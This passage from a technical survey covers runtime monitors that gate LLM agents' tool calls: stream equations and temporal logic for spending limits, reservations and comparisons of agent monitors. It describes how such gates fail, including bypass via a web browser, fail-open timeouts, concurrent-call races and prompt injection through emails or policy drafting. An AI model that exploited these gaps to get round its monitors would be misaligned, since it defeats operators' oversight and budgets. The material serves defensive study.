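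Analysis is still possible, however, when a rule tracks a single difference, such as payments minus refunds. Scheffel extends the Boolean fragment of TeSSLa with one stack of true-or-false values. The refund rule could push a value for each payment, remove one for each refund, and report a violation if a refund arrives when the stack is empty. Scheffel shows that a program can decide whether two specifications with one stack are equivalent, but gives no time bound. With two stacks, the language would be as powerful as a general computer.

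For the one-stack fragment, a program can also decide in exponential time whether the stack's height has a limit that holds for all inputs, and calculate that limit. One of Scheffel's examples stops adding values when the stack contains two, so its height is limited. The refund rule has no limit, since every payment without a refund makes the stack taller.

Counters that go down cause no difficulty when they stay within fixed limits, as with the daily allowance that carries over. The amount left is never more than 200, and all values below 0 can share one "overspent" state, so a finite automaton with 202 states is enough when amounts are whole numbers.

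### What the stream tools check

Stream tools perform several checks before a monitor starts. Lola tests for circular equations, and RTLola's type checker rejects streams that might read a missing value. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) describes a compiler that translates Lola into the programming language Rust, and adds a memory calculation and a proof that the monitor's code is correct.

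The compiler uses the offsets to determine how many values of each stream the monitor must store at once. One test specification triggers a warning when a drone's altitude is below 200 at the previous, current and next steps. The monitor has to store three altitudes, which take up 12 bytes as 32-bit integers, and its result is delayed by one step. Because the compiler reserves a fixed amount of memory for each stream, the monitor never has to allocate more while it runs.

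Proving that the code computes the right values is harder because Lola's definition refers to complete streams, but the monitor discards old values. The compiler therefore adds a second record that keeps every value. This record is used only for the proof, so the compiler can leave it out of the finished program. The verification toolkit Viper proves that the monitor's memory always matches the latest entries in this record and that each new value follows from the equations. The proof covers traces of any length and rules out memory errors and endless loops within a step.

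Compilation took less than 10 milliseconds, but the proofs took much longer:

| Specification | Result |
|---|---|
| Drone altitude | median of 225 seconds over 20 runs, never more than 600 |
| Network traffic | median of about 15 minutes over 20 runs, at most about 90 |
| Drone flight phases, without division | four runs succeeded in 6 to 16 minutes; others timed out, crashed or gave no clear result |

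Viper reported that certain inputs to the original flight-phase specification could cause a division by zero. An agent rule that divides by the number of transfers or by the time between two calls could fail in the same way.

These checks don't show that a rule does what its author intended, and the network specification is a good example. Its "workload" trigger should fire when the server receives too many bytes. As printed, the equations are:

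```
count    = if count[-1, 0] > 201 then 0 else count[-1, 0] + 1
workload = if count > 200 then workload[-1, 0] + 1 else 0
trigger workload > 25
```

The stream "count" rises to 202 and then resets to 0, so it is above 200 for only two steps in a row. "Workload" therefore never exceeds 2, and the trigger can never fire. Viper's proof succeeded anyway, because the Rust code implements these equations exactly. A test for triggers that can never fire would have caught the mistake easily, since "count" takes only 203 values and doesn't depend on the network traffic.

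## Can a stream monitor refuse a call before the money is spent?

A stream monitor can refuse a call if the program that runs the agent's tools holds each call until the monitor has evaluated it, and if no trigger depends on later events. All four payments rules qualify. It is harder to decide what to count when the monitor refuses a call, or when nobody knows a call's cost until it ends.

### Trying a call on the equations

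When R1's trigger fires at minute 200 of the payments trace, the last payment has already gone out. A gate receives the request before the tool runs:

1. It treats the requested call as the next event and computes every stream's value at that position.
2. If no trigger is true, it releases the call and keeps the new values.
3. If a trigger is true, it refuses the call and discards the new values, so its memory is the same as before the request.

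At minute 90 the gate has stored a session total of 350 and a total of 200 for payee A. The request to send A another 120 would raise these to 470 and 320. R4's trigger is true, so the gate refuses the request and restores the totals to 350 and 200. The equations are the same as before. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines a monitor for agents as a state, a function that decides and a function that updates the state. In a stream specification, the triggers decide and the other equations update the state.

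The gate cannot use forward offsets, because they refer to events that cannot happen until it has allowed or refused the call. It can use only specifications whose offsets are all zero or negative, which Kallwies and colleagues call "very efficiently monitorable".

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray asks that a gate be both sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the calls it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent requests. A gate that refuses every call is sound but not transparent, because a transparent gate never blocks or changes a call in a run that would have complied anyway.

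Ray's theorem concerns rules that at least one run satisfies. A deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent for such a rule if and only if two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
- The gate's memory is rich enough to recognise the rule's good prefixes, which are the beginnings of runs that do not yet contain a violation.

In Ray's model, that memory consists of the states, data cells and counters described earlier. If the gate may run any program, the second condition is that some program can decide whether a beginning is good.

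The three steps above prove one direction. To prove the other, suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite run breaks the rule, although each of its finite beginnings could still continue into a compliant run. If the agent requests the calls of this run one by one, a compliant continuation remains possible after each call, so transparency requires the gate to allow it. The gate therefore allows the entire violating run, which contradicts soundness.

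Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate has to allow the first payment because a confirmation may still come. If none comes, the money has already been spent. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but only where a payment can wait. Letting the gate replace a call with a different one does not make any more rules enforceable.

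A Lola specification without forward offsets expresses a safety property, because the events so far determine every trigger's value. For R1 to R4, refusing is also always safe, because an agent that makes no more transfers cannot break them.

A gate can't enforce a rule that forbids inaction, such as "at least one status report per hour", by refusing calls, because the violation is a missing call. Ray's theorem doesn't cover this case, because its traces record only actions, not the passage of time. Enforcement tools for MFOTL can also cause events. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) labels each kind of event by whether the enforcer can observe, suppress or cause it. A transfer is suppressable, and if status reports are causable, the enforcer can send the missing one itself.

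### Attempts and completed effects

Once a gate can refuse calls, a request for a transfer and the transfer itself are separate events. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a monitoring system built around this distinction. Suppose a monitor checks that the agent never makes an unapproved request, and the agent makes one. The gate blocks it, but the request still happened, so the "never" rule stays violated for the rest of the run. If the gate blocks whenever the monitor reports a violation, it will refuse every later request, including approved ones.

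Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour. On the payments trace, a fail-stop gate would refuse all five transfers from minute 90 on, and the agent would have spent 350. A recoverable gate checks only whether the current request is permitted, given the relevant history.

That history may consist of completed transfers or of all requested ones. The table shows both versions, assuming that the agent makes the same requests regardless of refusals:

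| Minute | Request | Gate counting completed transfers | Total counted | Gate counting attempts | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A 200 | allowed | 200 | allowed | 200 |
| 20 | B 150 | allowed | 350 | allowed | 350 |
| 90 | A 120 | refused (R4) | 350 | refused (R4) | 470 |
| 100 | C 10 | refused (R3) | 350 | refused (R3) | 480 |
| 110 | B 15 | allowed | 365 | allowed | 495 |
| 120 | B 5 | allowed | 370 | refused (R2) | 500 |
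| 200 | B 1 | allowed | 371 | refused (R1) | 501 |

The first gate lets the agent spend 371. The second lets it spend 365, although its counter for R1 has reached 501.

The choice can be explicit in the equations. Let "payee_ok", "rate_ok" and "payee_total_ok" be the checks for R3, R2 and R4. When R1 counts completed transfers, its equations are:

```
total_ok = spent[-1, 0] + amount <= 500
paid     = transfer and payee_ok and total_ok and rate_ok and payee_total_ok
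spent    = spent[-1, 0] + (if paid then amount else 0)
```

The gate releases a transfer when "paid" is true, and the equations assume that the transfer then succeeds. The version for attempts is shorter:

```
tried    = tried[-1, 0] + amount
total_ok = tried <= 500
```

For R2, the gate compares the current time with the time of an earlier transfer. At minute 120, the third most recent request was made at minute 90, which is too recent, but the third most recent completed transfer was at minute 10.

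With "paid" in the specification, the gate can keep all new values after a refusal, because the equations already leave "spent" unchanged. But R1's total then depends on the other three rules. Ray's class of rules that a program can analyse in advance doesn't allow one monitor to read another's state, so the specification falls outside it. If the surrounding program discards the new values instead, the four rules stay separate.

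In a temporal formula, the choice lies in which events the sum includes. Let transfer(i, p, a) be a request and done(i, p, a) a completed transfer. These conditions describe a violation of R1:

```
attempts:   (s <- SUM a (ONCE transfer(i, p, a))) AND s > 500
completed:  (s <- SUM a ((ONCE done(i, p, a)) OR transfer(i, p, a))) AND s > 500
```

The second formula adds the current request to the transfers completed so far, which gives 371 at minute 200. It needs no rollback, because a refused request never produces a "done" event. As with any recoverable gate, the monitor must evaluate the condition at the current request. Ferrando does this with a past-time formula in Reelay. In those tests, the gate blocked a report containing a secret and then allowed a harmless one.

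Counting attempts toward a budget is usually a mistake. One erroneous request for 10,000 would block all payments for the rest of the session, and an attacker could cause this with an instruction hidden in an email. Counting them toward a rate limit can be sensible because it restrains an agent that keeps retrying. If R2 counts attempts and R1 and R4 count completed transfers, the gate refuses the request at minute 120 but allows the one at minute 200, and the agent spends 366.

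A monitor should count an event that grants permission only after the event succeeds. A request to look up C, for example, must not make C a known payee. Ferrando's experiment follows this principle by counting an approval only after the approval tool has finished successfully, while a risky action counts as soon as the agent requests it.

Real agents also react to refusals. After the gate refuses 120 for A, the agent might ask for 100, which R4 permits. Ray ran 389 attack tasks with and without a gate that used a small language model to judge each call. The gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when the gate was present. Replaying a recorded trace, as in the table above, therefore shows which recorded requests a gate would refuse, but not how the session would have ended with the gate in place.

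### Conditions for prevention

A correct rule is not enough to keep the money in the account. Ferrando proves that completed effects never break a safety rule under four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. The system handles decisions and effects one at a time, so the gate checks each request against what has actually happened.
3. The gate answers before the call runs and rejects every request that would break the rule.
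4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, stops the call.

The proof is a short induction. The rule holds at the start because nothing has happened yet. A refused call changes nothing, and the third condition ensures that a released call keeps the rule intact.

Each condition can fail in an ordinary deployment. An agent with a general web browser might reach the bank's website without using the transfer tool, which violates the first. A gate that lets calls through when the monitor times out violates the fourth. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also evaluates actions before they take effect, and its guarantee similarly assumes that the enforcer mediates every action and observes events faithfully.

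The second condition fails when calls run concurrently. Suppose that at minute 200 the agent has spent 370 and requests 100 for A and 100 for B at once. If the gate checks each request against the stored total, each would bring it to 470, so the gate releases both and the total becomes 570. Logging the two requests in order doesn't prevent this. Ferrando notes that concurrent calls need an atomic check and release, so that no other check can run between a call's check and its release.

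### Budget overruns in practice

*Token Budgets* catalogs 63 confirmed incidents of these problems from 2023 to 2026, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 agent software projects. Each entry quotes the original report. Another 47 entries record missing budget features, feature requests and borderline cases. In one incident a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and in another a user lost $235 in four days.

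Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. Two people classified the entries independently. They agreed well on which were confirmed incidents but only moderately on the causes. The catalog shows that overruns recur across projects, but it can't show how common they are, because the entries came from a search for projects and reports that mentioned cost problems.

*Token Budgets* also compares three kinds of limit on an agent that repeatedly retries a failing task. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks for building agents, and the experiment used their limits on steps or turns. Two other systems add up costs after each call returns. The paper's own library, written in Rust, checks an estimate before each call. The budget was $0.0054, and the table shows average spending as a share of it:

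| Limit | gpt-4o-mini | claude-haiku-4-5 | llama-3.3-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | no run finished |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| AgentGuard-style check after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM check after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Rust library, check before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The call counters worked as designed, but limiting the number of calls doesn't reliably limit spending. With the same limit of four turns, one model used a third of the budget and another used nine times the budget. A check after each call stops the agent one call too late, much as R1's trigger does at minute 200. This matters more when the last call is expensive.

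The 0% spending in the last row means that the library refused the first call, so the agent did no work. A larger budget of two cents is a fairer test. With that budget, the other five systems overspent in all 30 of their runs, and the library overspent in none. Those runs were nearly identical because the model's randomness was switched off, but the library also stayed within budget in 160 runs that varied more.

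A four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimate also had no overruns with a single agent, so the advantage did not come from Rust. But a Python simulation of the library that used a cruder estimate spent 168% and 153% of the smaller budget with two of the models.

### Reserving an upper bound

The amount of a transfer is one of the call's arguments, so a gate for R1 can read the cost before the call runs. The cost of a language model call depends on how much text the model produces, but a gate can still enforce a budget by reserving the most the call could cost and correcting the reserved amount afterwards. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) gives the condition for releasing a call: the money already spent, plus all open reservations, plus the new estimate, must not exceed the limit.

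As stream equations, with "bound" for the most a requested call could cost:

```
admit = request and spent[-1, 0] + held[-1, 0] + bound <= limit
held  = held[-1, 0] + (if admit then bound else 0)
                    - (if ended then reserved else 0)
spent = spent[-1, 0] + (if ended then cost else 0)
```

When a call ends, the input stream "reserved" carries the amount that the gate had set aside for it, and "cost" carries the actual charge. If the end event doesn't include the reserved amount, a parameterized stream can store it for each call. With a limit of 500, a session might go like this:

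| Event | Spent | Held | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| request, at most 200 | 0 | 200 | released |
| request, at most 250 | 0 | 450 | released |
| request, at most 100 | 0 | 450 | refused, since 550 exceeds 500 |
| first call ends, cost 60 | 60 | 250 | |
| request, at most 100 | 60 | 350 | released |

Reservations also solve the problem of the two simultaneous payments. The request for A reserves 100, so the gate computes 370 + 100 + 100 = 570 for B and refuses. Only the checks have to run one at a time, so B's check doesn't have to wait for A's payment to finish.

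Syed and Silaghi prove that spending stays within the limit if reservations and final charges are processed as if one at a time, every call keeps its reservation until it ends, and every call costs exactly what the gate reserved. If some calls cost more than was reserved, spending exceeds the limit by at most the sum of those extra amounts. The second condition can fail because reservations expire, so that a crashed program cannot block part of the budget forever. If a reservation expires while its call is still running, another call can use the same money. In 122 database tests where calls kept their reservations, spending never exceeded the limit.

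*Token Budgets* tested the race between concurrent calls. Three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent, and each tried to make one call costing 23 units. With an ordinary shared counter, all three passed the check before any recorded its cost, so they spent 69 units in each of 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation of 31 units per call, no trial went over budget. However, the gate released only one call per trial because two reservations would have totaled 62 units, even though two calls would have cost only 46.

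Loose bounds therefore waste budget. The library's default estimate was 6.2 times the actual cost on average. The provider's token counter brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. In an experiment in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026), the gate denied one task outright because its first reservation, about 4 cents, exceeded the 2.5-cent allowance.

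A bound can also be too low if it leaves out hidden reasoning, which providers charge for on some models. *Token Budgets* puts this reasoning at 5 to 50 times the visible output, and the limit on output length that it uses for its bound does not cover it. The paper recommends setting a separate limit on reasoning with the provider.

Sometimes the gate never receives confirmation of a call's cost. In *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*, 6 of 221 requests had no confirmed charge. The program kept the full reservation for these and ended the task without a retry. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) is similarly cautious after a crash. The system doesn't assume that an unconfirmed action failed, and it doesn't repeat the action blindly. A payment that times out needs the same care, because the bank may have sent the money. If the gate releases the reservation and the agent tries again, the payee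 could receive the amount twice while R1's total includes it once.

Finally, the reported cost may be wrong. *Token Budgets* simulated a provider that reports only part of each charge. When the provider reported half, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their budgets, and the average overspend across all 1,000 was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded its budget, by 138% on average. Comparing the records with the true bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%, but 593 sessions still went over.

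## Which formalisms do agent monitors use today, and can the two styles be combined?

Of six agent monitors published in 2025 and 2026, five use temporal logic or a close relative for their rules, and the sixth only sets budgets and deadlines. None uses the stream languages Lola, RTLola or TeSSLa. When a rule needs a running total, other program code usually has to compute it before the logic can test the result. The two styles could therefore be combined by replacing that code with stream equations.

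### Six rule languages

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules use predicates such as Before, After and Forall. Agent-C translates them into first-order logic. Each time the model writes a tool call, a constraint solver checks whether the run could still continue in a way that satisfies the rules. In Agent-C's notation, R3 is:

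```
before(transfer(payee=p), True, f:lookup(), output(f) == p)
```

Here f is an earlier lookup and output(f) is its result. Rules can also query the tools' own data. For example, one of the retail rules checks whether a refund would go to the payment method used for the order.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and tools. Its policy language has six basic forms, such as "A only after B", and a variable can link an argument in one call to an argument in another. A solver checks the recorded trace against the policy.

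*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns a company manual into LTL formulas for the order of calls and solver constraints for their arguments. It treats the run as a game between the agent and its environment. It marks calls that make a violation unavoidable and calls that bring the agent closer to finishing its task, so the agent receives advice as well as refusals.

TRAC, described in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), uses plain LTL. A labeller, which can be a language model, determines which basic statements are true at each step. The monitor then uses a method called progression to rewrite the formula as the condition that the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, "no transfer until a lookup" becomes true at the first lookup, or false if a transfer comes first.

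ContrAgent, the contract system of Xiao and colleagues, splits each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor doesn't attribute the fault to the agent.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) defines contracts without using temporal logic. Each contract lists budgets for resources such as tokens, calls and money, sets a time limit, and ends when any budget runs out.

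In the table below, "outside" means the monitor can test the necessary fact or number, but other code or a labeller has to supply it.

| Monitor | Rule language | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | predicates translated into first-order logic | outside | outside | yes | outside |
| VIGIL | patterns over a finite trace | no | no | only if the agent looks up payees by name | no |
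| MENTOR | LTL and solver constraints | outside | outside | yes | outside |
| TRAC | LTL over labelled events | outside | outside | outside | outside |
| ContrAgent | finite-trace LTL over predicates and counters | outside | outside | outside | outside |
| Agent Contracts | budgets and time limits | yes | no | no | no |

VIGIL is limited on R3 because its variables can stand for arguments but not for results. It can match a transfer to A with a successful call lookup(A), but not with a call that returned A from an address book.

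ContrAgent's published predicates cover the number of calls and the tokens used, but a programmer would have to add sums over an argument and sliding windows. For data matching, one predicate compares an argument with a single stored value. If that value is the payee from the latest lookup, it is B from minute 5 on, and the monitor would wrongly refuse the payment to A at minute 10.

Agent Contracts can express R1 as a money budget, but its definitions conflict when spending equals the budget. Spending satisfies the constraint if it is at most the budget, but violates the contract if it is greater than or equal to the budget. At minute 120 of the payments trace, a total of exactly 500 would meet both conditions.

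Rules about order can also be written incorrectly. To require three calls in sequence, Kamath and colleagues combine three conditions, one for each pair of calls. For lookup, approval and transfer, the conditions are that some lookup precedes some approval, some approval precedes some transfer, and some lookup precedes some transfer. The run "approval, lookup, transfer, approval" satisfies all three because the first two can refer to different approvals, but no approval comes between the lookup and the transfer. Nested "once" operators avoid this mistake because each one starts from the event that the previous one found.

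### What their own tests found

| Monitor | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 115 retail tasks with GPT-5 | the agent followed the rules in 100% of tasks, up from 92% |
| VIGIL | 152 recorded runs | found 69 of 72 violating runs and flagged 8 of 80 harmless ones |
| MENTOR | three benchmarks in eight domains | small open models with MENTOR complied better than proprietary models without it |
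| TRAC | detecting violations of rules about order | small labelling models with TRAC matched or beat frontier models acting as judges |
| ContrAgent | customer-service procedures in seven domains | correct blocking of forbidden tasks rose from 32% to 98% |
| Agent Contracts | four experiments | 90% fewer tokens in iterative workflows |

Agent-C reaches 100% by design, because it releases only calls that the solver finds compatible with the formal rules. The increase in tasks completed within the rules is more informative. That share rose from 71% to 74% with GPT-5, and from 26% to 53% with the smaller open model Qwen3-32B. After a refusal, the agent can try again to choose a permitted call.

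Formal monitors did better than language-model judges when violations depended on several calls. In Li and colleagues' tests, a judge that saw the whole run found 48 of the 72 violating runs. On AgentDojo, where one call often reveals the violation, the judge and VIGIL performed almost equally. In Xiao and colleagues' customer-service test, a second model that judged every call blocked 98% of forbidden tasks but let the agent finish only 24% of permitted ones. The agent finished 90% of permitted tasks with ContrAgent, almost as many as without a monitor.

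When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 23 models on the same customer-service procedures, rules about values and thresholds accounted for 74% to 100% of the violations that ContrAgent caught for each model. Many of these rules only compare an argument with a limit, so this is evidence of a need for numeric tests but not of a need for running totals.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a rule similar to R3 on AgentDojo. The rule blocks an action whose target came from a tool's output, unless the user named that target or it belongs to a set of legitimate targets. In replays of runs by 22 models, the rule reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and blocked 0.8% of harmless runs. However, the set of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have.

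### RTLola for automated decisions

Researchers have applied RTLola to automated decision systems, which is a related problem. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, use it to monitor whether such a system treats groups of people differently. They added probability operators to the language. With these, a specification that reports when two groups' approval rates differ by more than 10 percentage points takes one line:

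```
trigger abs(approved.prob(given: g) - approved.prob(given: ¬g)) > 0.1
```

The input stream "approved" is true for each approval, and g marks members of one group. An operator could use the same rule to compare how often a support agent grants refunds to two groups of customers.

Previously, specification writers had to build such rates from parameterized streams and aggregations, which Baumeister and colleagues call error-prone even for experts. For COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the new operators shortened a specification from 30 lines to 13 and cut its output streams from seven to three. Ready-made operators for budgets and totals per payee could also shorten agent rules.

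FairMon also monitored content moderation in the Google Play Store during December 2025. Over 90% of moderation was automated throughout the month for Italian and English content, but the share for German content often fell below 80%. These are statistics over many separate decisions, so the study doesn't test RTLola on sequences of tool calls or as a gate.

### Two monitors behind one decision

The simplest way to combine two styles is to run separate monitors and block a call if either one rejects it. Ferrando tested this in AgenticRV with an agent that repairs computer systems. One monitor, written in Reelay's temporal logic, required an approval and a checkpoint shortly before any repair. It also rejected reports the application had labelled secret. The other was an ordinary program that checked each report's text and destination.

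The experiment ran seven scripted sequences of calls under each of four configurations:

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 |
| temporal only | 2 | 0 |
| program only | 2 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report sent to an unapproved address and a secret report that the application had wrongly labelled harmless. The program missed one repair with no approval and another with an outdated approval. Ferrando wrote these cases to show what each monitor contributes, so the numbers do not estimate how often the combination would work in practice.

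In a second experiment, the agent obtained approvals in one software framework and sent reports through another. Each report needed an approval for its own incident. When the monitors received events from both frameworks, they blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers, an approval for incident A let a report on incident B through. When the temporal monitor received only the reporting events, it blocked both safe reports because it had no record of the approvals.

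For the payments agent, a stream monitor could check R1 and a temporal monitor could check R3. Without the payees' names, the R3 monitor would fail in the same way as the monitor without incident identifiers. Speed would not be a problem. In Ferrando's timing tests, one monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to a tool call and eight added 0.9, although these monitors did no real computation.

Separate monitors work less well when one rule mixes both styles. Suppose a transfer that brings the session total above 300 needs an earlier approval. The stream monitor tracks the total and the temporal monitor tracks approvals, so neither can check the rule alone. If each rejects a transfer whenever its own condition fails, even small transfers will need approval, so one monitor has to pass its result to the other.

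### Arithmetic in the solver

A constraint solver can do arithmetic as part of a temporal check. Li and colleagues use the fact that a recorded trace has finitely many events, so a condition on "every earlier event" becomes a finite list of conditions. Their language has no sums, but the same method could turn R1 at minute 200 into:

```
200 + 150 + 120 + 10 + 15 + 5 + 1 <= 500
```

The solver would find this false, but ordinary addition would do just as well, and the expression gets longer with every transfer.

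Solvers are more useful when a value can still be changed. If a call's arguments break a constraint, MENTOR can search for arguments that are permitted. At minute 90, A has already received 200, so R4 requires 200 + amount <= 300. The solver could suggest any amount up to 100 instead of the requested 120.

But these systems combine order and arithmetic only at the current call. Suppose the agent has 100 left under R1 and wants to accept a bill for 150, and another rule requires it to pay every bill it accepts. Agent-C searches for a possible continuation, but if the session total comes from the payment tool, the solver can assume any total at later steps, so Agent-C allows the agent to accept a bill it can't pay. MENTOR's game covers the choice of tools but not their arguments, and ContrAgent treats each comparison as a separate true-or-false statement. As Anand and colleagues and Xiao and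 colleagues describe them, neither method would detect the problem in advance.

### A stream layer beneath a formula

ContrAgent's counters suggest a third design, in which equations compute the numbers and a formula tests the results. For R1 together with R3, the equations are:

```
total    = total[-1, 0] + amount
total_ok = total <= 500
```

At each event, the stream layer passes the value of "total_ok" to the temporal monitor, which checks this MFOTL formula:

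```
ALWAYS FORALL p, a.
  transfer(p, a) IMPLIES (total_ok() AND ONCE returned(p))
```

| Minute | Transfer | total | total_ok | Earlier lookup of this payee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | A 120 | 470 | true | yes | allowed |
| 100 | C 10 | 480 | true | no | breaks R3 |
| 110 | B 15 | 495 | true | yes | allowed |
| 120 | B 5 | 500 | true | yes | allowed |
| 200 | B 1 | 501 | false | yes | breaks R1 |

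The equation computes the total, and the formula matches the payees. The mixed rule from before is now easy to write too. Its author adds a stream that is true when the total exceeds 300, and the formula requires an earlier approval whenever that stream is true.

The two layers have to stay synchronised, so "total_ok" must belong to the same event as the transfer it describes, or the formula will test an old total. If the combined monitor acts as a gate, both layers must undo any updates from a refused call, or the stream layer will count an attempt as a payment. ContrAgent does this by removing rejected calls and their counter updates from the monitored trace.

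Before a run, Lola's checks for circular equations and bounded memory still apply to the stream part, and a program can also check whether the total can ever exceed the limit.

For the formula part, the simplest approach is to let "total_ok" take any sequence of values. If a property holds for all such sequences, it also holds for the real one. But the program may find a violation that can't occur, such as one where "total_ok" is false at one event and true at the next, even though the total never falls. The author can rule this out by adding the assumption that "total_ok" stays false once it becomes false.

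Xiao and colleagues use similar assumptions to look for conflicts between contracts. They tell the checker, for instance, that a count of at most 5 can't also be greater than 7. The checker then tests whether all the contracts can apply and be satisfied together. If not, it lists the smallest groups of contracts that can't.

The split loses information when two rules depend on the same amounts. If R1's limit were 300, R4 would be redundant, but a program can't determine this from a formula that contains only "total_ok" and "payee_total_ok". It would have to analyse the equations as well. R1 and R3 don't have this problem because neither depends on the other's state. Both also belong to the class of rules for which Ray showed that a program can decide whether a violation is possible (R3 if each lookup event returns one payee).

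A stream equation can also use a formula's results. An operator who wants to suspend an agent after its third breach of R3 could count violations of the formula with one equation. HLola's operator libraries let an author write the formula and the equation in one file, as long as the formula doesn't need MFOTL's variables. Ferrando mentions another tool, TP-DejaVu, that combines operational and declarative monitoring for traces with data.

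### Rules written by language models

Several of these systems use a language model to translate written policies into formal rules. The published results mostly measure how well the finished monitor works, not how many rules the model translated correctly.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write Agent-C rules from a retail policy. With these rules, a small open model followed the policy in every task and completed 42.11% of them, the same scores as with handwritten rules. The generated rules were not identical to the handwritten ones and tended to repeat checks that other tools' rules already covered. The equal scores show that the generated rules were good enough for this benchmark's tasks, but the two sets could still give different results on other runs.

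In VIGIL, Claude Opus 4.6 drafts the policy from a skill's documentation. The draft may use only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run. Ordinary code rejects drafts that break this rule and reports clauses that the model could not translate. VIGIL's recall of 95.8% and precision of 89.6% therefore include the effects of translation errors. When Li and colleagues removed a structured intermediate step from the translation, recall fell to 90.3% and precision to 86.7%. The model then more often wrote broad bans on single actions where the policy required actions in a certain order.

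In one mistranslation, the policy generated from a rule about bulk calendar changes left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. This mistake may have been more likely because "bulk" describes a quantity and VIGIL's language has no counting operator.

Drafting a policy for each run also creates a security risk, because the model's input includes text samples from the run, which may contain an attacker's instructions. Li and colleagues suggest translating each skill once and reusing the policy to save time, since translation takes 4.05 of the 4.38 seconds that VIGIL needs on average. Reusing a policy would also give attackers fewer chances to influence it.

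Xiao and colleagues have the model fill in templates, translate the resulting formulas back into English, and ask a person to review them. In a replay of 5,435 unsafe customer-service runs, the contracts caught about 75%. Correcting the most influential input to the monitor raised this share by only 0.3 percentage points. They conclude that the monitor missed most of the remaining runs because no contract covered the violation. Reviewing each translated rule would not reveal that a rule is missing.

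MENTOR adds tests to the translation. One model translates the manual, while another writes example traces and labels each as compliant or not. Ordinary code compares the labels with the formal rules' verdicts. The translator then revises the rules or disputes a label, and a third model settles any remaining disagreements. Anand and colleagues say agreement is evidence of a good translation but not proof, since the tests will also pass if both models misread the manual in the same way.

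Example traces could also catch boundary mistakes, such as >= in place of > in R1's trigger, but only if the model that writes the tests includes a trace in which spending is exactly 500.
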